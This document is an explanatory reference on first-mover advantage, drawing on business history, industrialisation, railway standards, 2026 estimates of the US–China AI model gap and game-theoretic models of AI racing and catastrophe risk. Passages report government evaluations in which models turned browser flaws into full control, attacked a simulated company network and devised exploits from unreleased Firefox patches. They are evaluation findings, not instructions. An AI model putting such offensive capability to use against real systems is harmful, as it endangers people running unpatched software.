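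Among pioneers of durable goods such as video recorders, 67 percent failed, compared with 28 percent of pioneers of goods such as soap and soft drinks. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. AI models change faster than any of these products, so the outlook is worse for an AI company that relies on having been first.

Haste could explain some of the failures, although Tellis and Golder's study did not measure how many pioneers failed for this reason. They warned in MarketingProfs that companies which stake everything on being first often rush out "incomplete, inferior, and flawed products", which is similar to the worry about racing in AI.

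### What later studies changed

*First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) questions how Golder and Tellis drew the boundaries of their markets. Golder and Tellis treat 3M as the pioneer of copying machines and Xerox as a follower. But 3M's machine needed coated paper, while Xerox's used plain paper. If plain-paper copiers are a separate market, Xerox was the pioneer and a very successful one. Many arguments about who came first depend on how the market is defined, and so does the question of who leads in AI.

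Whether a study finds an advantage for pioneers also depends heavily on its methods. Lieberman and Montgomery describe an analysis by Vanderwerf and Mahon of 90 tests from 22 studies. A study that used four questionable methods, such as measuring success only by market share, had a 99 percent chance of finding that pioneers did better, compared with 8 percent for a study that used none of them. Leaving out failed companies, another of the four, made no significant difference by itself, although Golder and Tellis had blamed it for about half of the gap between their estimate of pioneers' average market share and earlier estimates.

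Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, confirmed that pioneers sold more than later entrants, but found that pioneers' higher costs eventually outweighed the extra sales. Pioneers made larger profits than followers for about 12 to 14 years and smaller ones afterwards. They could keep their profit advantage if they had patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about the alternatives.

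*The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) examined 34 kinds of frequently purchased consumer goods and found that pioneers with a longer head start gained a larger advantage in market share. The second company to enter took more than two decades to erase that advantage. The study covered only brands that survived, so its findings describe the more successful pioneers.

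A change of technology can end an advantage much sooner. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes research finding that Europe's pioneers of second-generation mobile service lost their advantage in market share and profits when the third generation arrived. Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though being first helps in some circumstances. Still, a pioneer that earns high profits for ten years has benefited from its lead even if it later goes out of business.

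### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and Parliament tried to stop others from catching up. A 1718 law punished people who recruited skilled workers to go abroad. A 1774 law banned the export of machines for making cotton and linen cloth, and Parliament later extended the ban to other machinery.

Skilled workers left anyway. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789, having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, 19 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's business became one of the largest engineering firms in Europe. Parliament repealed the ban on recruiting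 workers in 1824 and the ban on exporting machines in 1843.

The laws probably delayed some competitors, but differences in costs and skills protected Britain more. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the early machines saved labour, which was expensive in Britain, and burned coal, which was cheap there. In much of Europe they were unprofitable until engineers made them more efficient. Foreign buyers also lacked mechanics who could build and repair them.

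Each British invention spread within a few decades, yet in the mid-nineteenth century Britain still made about half of the world's iron. It stayed ahead because it kept improving its methods and had built a large industry around them. A country can therefore lose its monopoly on every invention and still lead for a long time. Sytsma, whose economic model describes how a lead in AI might compound, notes that Britain's advantage eventually spread to other countries despite efforts to prevent it.

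### The advantages of coming late

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, explained in the 1950s how late industrialisers could grow faster than Britain had. A country far behind can borrow a large stock of finished technology and skip the older versions. He noted that German ironworks soon had better blast furnaces than English ones, and that by the early twentieth century southern Russia's furnaces were overtaking Germany's. Late industrialisers also found substitutes for what they lacked. Germany had fewer private fortunes to invest than Britain, so large banks financed its factories. In Russia, where banks were weak, the state financed them with taxes.

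The Dutch historian Jan Romein argued in a 1937 essay that an early lead can also hold back later progress, which he called the handicap of a head start. On a visit to London, he wondered why gas lamps still lit the streets when other capitals had changed to electric light. He reasoned that London had little reason to replace lighting that was already adequate, while a city without street lamps could install the newest kind.

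Both men described real patterns, but neither pattern always holds. Most countries that were behind Britain in 1800 fell further behind over the next hundred years. A lesson drawn only from Germany, Russia and the United States leaves out the countries that failed to catch up. Golder and Tellis found the same mistake in studies of pioneers, which left out the pioneers that failed. A leader can also avoid Romein's handicap if it is willing to make its own products obsolete. Golder and Tellis give the example of Gillette, which kept its lead in razors by introducing new models that took sales from its old ones.

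### Ding's argument about diffusion

Many scholars think a country rises to the top by dominating invention in a new industry and collecting monopoly profits from it. Ding (2021), in an Oxford thesis that later became a book, argued instead that a country's rise depends on how widely it uses a *general-purpose technology*, one that keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy and combines well with other inventions. Wide use takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to different industries, and a few brilliant inventors cannot replace them.

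The late nineteenth century is the main test of whether dominating a new industry gives a country the economic lead. A British chemist founded the synthetic dye industry in 1856, but by 1914 German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain in output per person around 1900.

Ding credits this largely to machine tools, which cut metal accurately enough to make interchangeable parts. American factories used them for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Britain had access to the same technology and bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield in the 1850s. But the United States trained more mechanical engineers, partly in colleges that Congress began to support in 1862, and its manufacturers applied the methods in many more industries. Americans were also good at using basic chemical processes on a large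 scale, even though the best chemists were German.

The case fits Ding's theory well, but the United States also had a huge internal market, abundant raw materials and scarce, expensive labour, which gave manufacturers reasons to mechanise. We cannot separate these causes using a single case. In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. The book examines how technology contributed to Britain's economic leadership, if technology was the driving force.

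Japan is a counterexample to the older theory. Its companies dominated consumer electronics and other advanced industries in the 1980s, but Japan did not overtake the United States. Ding argues that this was because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. In a 2025 roundtable on the book, David Kang argued that Japan was never likely to catch up. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed about twice the output per person to have the larger economy. China has no such obstacle, so Japan's failure is only weak evidence that China will also fail to overtake the United States.

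Other contributors to the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raised broader objections. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will prove to be general-purpose technologies, so Ding's theory explains the past better than it guides policy. It also covers little of the politics, such as who loses from a new technology and tries to block it. Drezner adds that if diffusion takes decades, shifts in power begin long before anybody notices them, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

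Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know how to identify in advance which schools and institutions will spread a technology effectively. Otherwise, the only evidence that a country's institutions were good is that the country succeeded. They also ask whether AI is an exception because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. If AI systems could do the work of the engineers who adapt a technology to each industry, a shortage of engineers would matter much less, and a lead in models could become a lead in adoption within a few years.

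As long as AI needs people to fit it into factories, hospitals and armies, a country gains more from training those people than from having the best model a few months early. Electric motors took decades to raise productivity because manufacturers had to rebuild their factories around them, which they would have had to do even with better motors. Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China to train the people needed.

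### Standards and installed base

A temporary lead can establish a standard that outlasts it. When one type of equipment has a large *installed base*, meaning that many people already own it, newcomers have a reason to choose equipment that works with it. Economists call this a *network effect*, in which each user makes the standard more valuable to the others.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example of an early standard that lasted. George Stephenson built the first British main lines with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, and his trains ran faster in official trials in 1845. But by then Britain had about 1,900 miles of the narrower track and only 270 of the wider. In 1846 Parliament required most new lines to use Stephenson's gauge, and the Great Western converted the last of its track in 1892. More than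 half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge, but it did not preserve Britain's lead, because locomotive builders in any country could use it.

Thomas Edison's early lead in electric power did not last. His first American power station opened in New York in 1882 and supplied direct current, and he had about 120 stations by the end of 1887. Direct current at low voltage could not travel much more than a mile. George Westinghouse began selling alternating current in 1886. Transformers could raise its voltage to send it long distances, then lower it again for customers. Edison campaigned against alternating current as deadly. Engineers then developed converters that let the new power stations supply the old direct-current equipment, so cities could change systems gradually. Edison's installed base slowed the change but did not stop it, and New York's last direct-current customers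 kept their supply until 2007.

The two cases differ in how much better the newcomer was and how easily it could connect to existing systems. Brunel's railway was somewhat faster, but passengers and goods had to change trains wherever the gauges met. Alternating current could reach places that Edison could not serve, and converters removed most of the cost of switching. The UCLA Anderson Review adds that network effects make going first riskier on digital platforms, because a pioneer that misjudges what customers want finds it hard to adjust later.

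AI models have shown little lock-in of this kind so far, as Perplexity's offer of a Chinese model to its subscribers suggests. Chips fit the theory of first-mover advantage better because they are a scarce input that the leader can control. Sytsma observes that when DeepSeek appeared to match American models in January 2025 through more efficient methods, it narrowed the capability gap but did not close the infrastructure gap.

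### Railway brakes and signals

People who favour regulating AI sometimes argue that safety rules should speed up its adoption, just as good brakes let trains go faster. Railway history allows a test of this. George Westinghouse's automatic brake, developed in the early 1870s, kept compressed air in a pipe running the length of the train. Letting the air out applied the brakes, so they came on automatically if the train broke in two.

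In Britain, government inspectors urged railway companies for years to fit automatic brakes but could not compel them. On 12 June 1889, the crew of an overloaded excursion train split it on a steep hill near Armagh, in Ireland. Its brakes were not automatic, and the detached carriages rolled back into another train. About 80 people died, many of them children. Within three months Parliament had required automatic brakes on passenger trains. It also required interlocking, which prevents a signalman from setting conflicting routes, and block signalling, which allows only one train at a time on each section of track. Most of the large English companies already used both signalling systems, so the law mainly forced the slower ones to follow.

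American railways fitted air brakes to passenger trains without a federal law, because fast services needed them. Fitting them to freight trains was harder because companies constantly exchanged wagons, and a wagon with air brakes was of little use in a train of wagons without them. Each company therefore had a reason to let the others pay first. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railways to put power brakes on enough wagons for the driver to control the train. It also required couplers that joined automatically, so that workers did not have to stand between moving wagons. Regulators extended the deadline from 1898 to 1900. Coupling accidents fell from nearly 11,000 in 1892 to just over 2,000 in 1902, although the railways employed more people.

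British freight trains show what could happen without such a rule. The 1889 law covered only passenger trains, and the collieries and other businesses that owned many of the goods wagons did not want to pay for brakes. In 1955, when the nationalised railway announced a plan to fit continuous brakes to all its wagons, most still had none. British freight trains had to run slowly as a result, while American ones had become much longer and heavier.

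The rules sped up the adoption of safety equipment where each company was waiting for the others, and the equipment made trains more productive. The rules did little to spread the railways, which had already reached most of both countries under much weaker rules. The benefit also depended on equipment that worked. Had Congress required power brakes in 1886, railways would have had to buy brakes that could wreck their freight trains. In trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887, air brakes on long freight trains took hold at the front first, and the rear wagons crashed into those ahead. Westinghouse redesigned the valve to act faster, six years before Congress made power brakes compulsory.

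## How far ahead the leading models are and how fast others catch up

Epoch AI calculated that from 2023 to about the start of 2026, Chinese AI models took an average of seven months to match the best American ones. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. Other estimates from 2026 vary from a few weeks to nine months, mostly because they measure different things.

### Three ways to measure a lead

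Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models trail American ones by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. A single benchmark would not work for long, because models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. By estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

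This method measures a backward-looking gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, and a leader needs it to estimate how long its newest ability will stay exclusive. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of five to six months, but expected Chinese models to need nine to eleven months to match the best American model of April 2026.

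The score gap compares the best American and Chinese models on one date. Bloomberg Intelligence found an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026. The gap fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was around 3 percent by early October, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead as of March and called the gap "effectively closed".

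The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have trained on. It committed to the list before seeing any results. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, though it looked only two months behind on the benchmarks for which DeepSeek had chosen to publish results.

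The private tests account for much of the difference. On a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI rated them at 800 and 1,260 points on its overall scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 12 times as good, so on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

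### Converting months to points

A gap of 3 percent sounds much smaller than a gap of several months, but the two can be the same gap. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.17 points a month. A seven-month lead is then worth

7 × 14 / 12 ≈ 8.2 points.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, had a preliminary score of 155.5, compared with 160 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The 4.5-point gap is less than 3 percent of Fable 5's score, but at the usual rate it equals almost four months of progress.

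The percentage also depends on where the scale begins. Epoch AI chose scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 for GPT-5. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5 would be 7.5 percent, with no change in either model. Percentages mean more on a test marked from 0 to 100, but the gap shrinks as both models approach full marks.

A lead in points can be reliably converted into months, or the reverse, only while progress is steady, and progress was not steady in 2026. Between January and May, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. Gaining 8 points would take seven months at 14 points a year, so the frontier must have been moving faster than 14 points a year. Progress later sped up again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.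 That was 14 points more than Fable 5, which had come out five months earlier.

When a leader jumps ahead like this, the gap in points widens immediately. The gap in months is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, so it widens only if time passes and the follower fails to improve.

### Why the estimates for 2026 disagree

Kimi K3 convinced many people that the American lead was nearly over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the lead, assumed to be six to twelve months, might have collapsed. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) said that the lead, which some experts had put at three years or more in 2022, had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", but he also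 told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

How far behind Kimi K3 was depends on the test. scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and tasks done as an agent, which suited Kimi K3. The model also beat every American model in a ranking based on people's preferences among web pages. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which some American models scored close to 90 percent.

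Kimi K3 was also well behind the most capable models at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned about 20 of them into full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

The timing of releases made the gap look smaller too. Kimi K3 came out while American companies were, scaling01 suspected, holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty. They released much stronger models in the autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent figure also predates Fable 5.2 by a month. Later in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. In November, Dan Wang's Freedom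 Frequency article gave the estimate of six to nine months quoted at the start of this reference.

| Date in 2026 | Estimated gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2.7% | Scores of the best American and Chinese models (Stanford) |
| May | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, including private tests (CAISI) |
| June | 6% | Performance scores (Bloomberg Intelligence) |
| July | 1.5 or 5 months | Kimi K3 on two different indexes (scaling01) |
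| Early October | 3% | Performance scores (Bloomberg Intelligence) |
| Late October | 6–7 months | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity (Epoch AI) |
| November | 6–9 months | Leading laboratories in each country (Wang) |

From these figures, the overall gap in late 2026 appears to be about what it has been since 2023. Kimi K3's five-month lag is within the range Epoch AI had already recorded, and thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Chinese companies did gain quickly in coding and everyday tasks, which make up most of the measures that showed record-low gaps. The newest Chinese models' position is less certain. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap is only two to three months.

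Warnings that China may fall further behind are forecasts, so they are consistent with a narrow gap today. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to cause trouble for China, and gives a gap of up to nine months. China has been further behind than that before, by fourteen months.

### How followers catch up

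Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives copying ideas as one explanation for how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with far less compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up.

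Copying an idea still takes time. A new training run may last three months, during which the leader keeps improving. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn everything they need from published research. Openness also helps the leaders, because they can read their rivals' papers.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model on the outputs of its R1 model, the smaller model scored 94 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97. On harder science questions it scored 62 percent to R1's 72, and the smallest model trained this way scored only 34. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments that models process) can be enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation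 reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten.

People who build models disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the large gains come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. A follower has to do that work itself. It adds that Chinese companies could pay human experts for the starting data, but distill because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to blaming a whole country when Anthropic accused three companies out of many.

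Ending distillation would therefore slow Chinese developers but not stop them. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, but tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it may have a large influence and seems fixable.

Open-weight releases now do little to help China catch up with the United States, because the best open models are mostly Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 140 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, when a model from China's Alibaba already had 145. But open weights still spread progress within China and let companies in other countries build on Chinese models.

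Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs. As of 2022, 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers had gone to university in China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. But most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Migration probably helps the United States more than it helps the countries behind it.

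There is less public evidence about theft. In 2023 an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal work, but that is far less than a finished model. A successful theft might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

Chinese companies also get American chips by renting them abroad or buying smuggled ones. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. For comparison, Nvidia expected new export restrictions to cost it $8 billion of sales in one quarter of 2025. Smuggling on that scale could supply a few developers but could not replace an open market.

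### What could widen the gap

Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent. This ratio of about seven to one is the same as Wang's. The gap between individual companies can be larger. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Chip production suggests the gap will widen. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic favours tighter controls, but its critics in China also describe problems with Chinese chips. Yu Xiaohui, who formerly led a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that these chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one. Wang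 thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to compete with the best American ones.

Companies can train good models despite a chip shortage. According to Gul, Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The shortage does more to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. If China solved its chip shortage, electricity would not hold it back, because it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States.

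Epoch AI thinks the gap in models has stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute has too. On that view, the American lead should grow over the next two or three years as new data centres open. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has said the gap may already be widening.

The leaders could also pull away by using AI to do AI research, since they can run more copies of better models. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, September 2026), JS Denain of Epoch AI discussed OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on its coding agent was doubling every month. He took this as a sign that they find the agent valuable, but not as strong evidence that progress will soon accelerate by itself. Fable 5.2's jump two months later fits an acceleration, although one model could be ahead of the trend for other reasons. Followers also benefit from AI assistance.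 Kimi K3, for example, was among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster.

### What the figures leave out

Public scores exclude models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's employees were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected customers got it and more than three months before the public could use Fable 5, a model of similar ability. A comparison of public releases would therefore have understated the lead by about three months. Chinese companies keep some models private too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs longer before release, which might add another month to the true gap.

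Developers can also choose flattering benchmarks or train their models to do well on them. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, 24 of them for vision or agentic tasks. The results included no tests of cybersecurity or long documents and, in scaling01's view, no serious mathematics. American companies have the same incentive to choose tests that suit them, so CAISI's private tests are especially useful.

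Average scores are a poor guide to reliability. In a simulated attack on a small company network, Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in 6 and 7. The difference might not matter to an attacker who can retry without consequences, but it would to one whose first failure sets off an alarm. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked out how to attack six versions, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The head start that Firefox's developers got from Mythos Preview protects only people who have installed the fixes.

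Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones. Kimi K3 was 40 percent cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than a comparable small OpenAI model, depending on the task. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open models.

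China may already lead in some kinds of adoption. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the month to early October 2026, processing about 85 trillion tokens, and several other Chinese models were in the top ten. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and Epoch AI says most Claude users don't access it there. Within China, Wang sees a better coordinated effort to put AI into industry and a public much more willing to accept it. In a Stanford survey, 84 percent of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share. That survey result measures optimism rather than use, though, and Wang also thinks China's weak economy is holding its companies back.

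### Whether policy wrongly assumes a lasting lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that governments are giving up safety rules for a lead that won't last. This trade makes sense only if moving faster for a short time produces a lasting lead. Abiri says the American lead almost vanished in about a year, although the United States had ten times China's compute and, in 2024, almost twelve times its private investment in AI. This is Abiri's answer to people who expect a lasting lead because of the cost of data centres, the controls on chips, and the trouble customers would have in switching to another model.

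Abiri's main evidence is a popular ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test.

China was catching up more slowly than these figures suggest. By the end of 2024, leading models were near the maximum score on both tests, so their scores could hardly differ. Stanford put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, so it had not continued to shrink towards zero. An American model has ranked first on Epoch AI's index throughout.

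Abiri is right that the United States cannot keep any particular capability to itself for long. But it has repeatedly reached new ones first, so its overall lead has lasted much longer than its lead in any one capability. This lead can be enough for limited uses, such as repairing software, but not for permanent dominance.

Abiri's figures understate the case against deregulation, because a follower that copies the leader speeds up when the leader does. Suppose the lead is six months and four-fifths of the follower's speed comes from copying the leader. By the catch-up formula given earlier, if the leader became permanently 10 percent faster, its lead would eventually grow to only about 6.1 months. If copying instead became 10 percent less effective, the lead would grow to 6.7 months.

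A safety rule that made American developers 10 percent slower would also shorten the lead only slightly, from six months to about 5.8. If only half of China's speed came from American progress, the lead would fall to 5.3 months. If none of it did, the lead would shrink by more than a month every year until it was gone.

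## Mathematical models of how a lead affects safety

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to work out when a developer that is ahead would use its lead to be careful. In their models, each side chooses how fast to go or how many precautions to take, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. The solution is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own. The modellers reach different conclusions about leads, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the winner gets.

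### The leader's choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

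A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The prize for winning safely, rather than having a rival win safely, is therefore *e*.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. The follower would then succeed with probability *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e* when that happens, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays only if

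*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to *D*/*e* and still win. If its lead is larger than *e*, it can take full precautions.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 raises the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

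This is the simplest form of the argument for a lead, and it depends on *e* staying the same as the lead grows. The model also measures a lead in units of safety. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can set its safety level 0.2 higher than the follower's and still tie, but nobody knows how many months that lead would be.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners. They compared three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

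In the model, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero in that case, 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who knows that its rival is close behind. When enmity is lower, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own, because a team that is well ahead can see that it has time to be careful. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both teams know both.

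More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best and second best is µ/(*n* + 1), so the lead shrinks as competitors join. When enmity and µ are both 1 and everyone's capability is public, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

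For an American AI company, *D* is probably its lead over another American company, so a long US lead over China does not make the race among American companies safer.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical model of such a race. Three laboratories go through a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to put into making models more capable. It always puts 5 percent into safety research, and its customers use the rest.

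In Gan's model, a capable AI system is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. In the baseline, a year of research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three laboratories. If no catastrophe occurs, one laboratory wins a commercial prize equal to half the industry's final value, and arriving early improves its odds. A one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a laboratory's chance of winning from a third to 55 percent.

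Consider a laboratory deciding whether to take one more month. The delay costs it 0.25 percent of its expected value because it gets paid later, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize fall. In return its own models become safer, but they account for only a third of the danger. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if an extra month for everyone would reduce the total danger by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this the laboratory's hurdle. The general formula is

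hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

A rule that applied to all three laboratories would be much easier to justify. It would reduce the total danger without making any laboratory fall behind, so the only loss from a month's delay would be the 0.25 percent from later payment. The table shows the results in Gan's baseline.

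| | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
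| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. The laboratories still finish because Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months they have almost 3,000 times as much. Few governments would accept a delay of more than four years. A 12-month limit is more realistic, and the probability of catastrophe in that row is still almost one-half.

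The contest for first place explains much of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on which cause Gan removes first. If the prize went to a laboratory at random, the probability would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap. If each laboratory first counted all of the danger its research creates, instead of a third of it, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that would close the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

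Extra safety work reduces risk less than it could because racing laboratories respond by going faster. If each put 25 percent of its compute into safety, they would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety effort under a common rule, it would be 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed.

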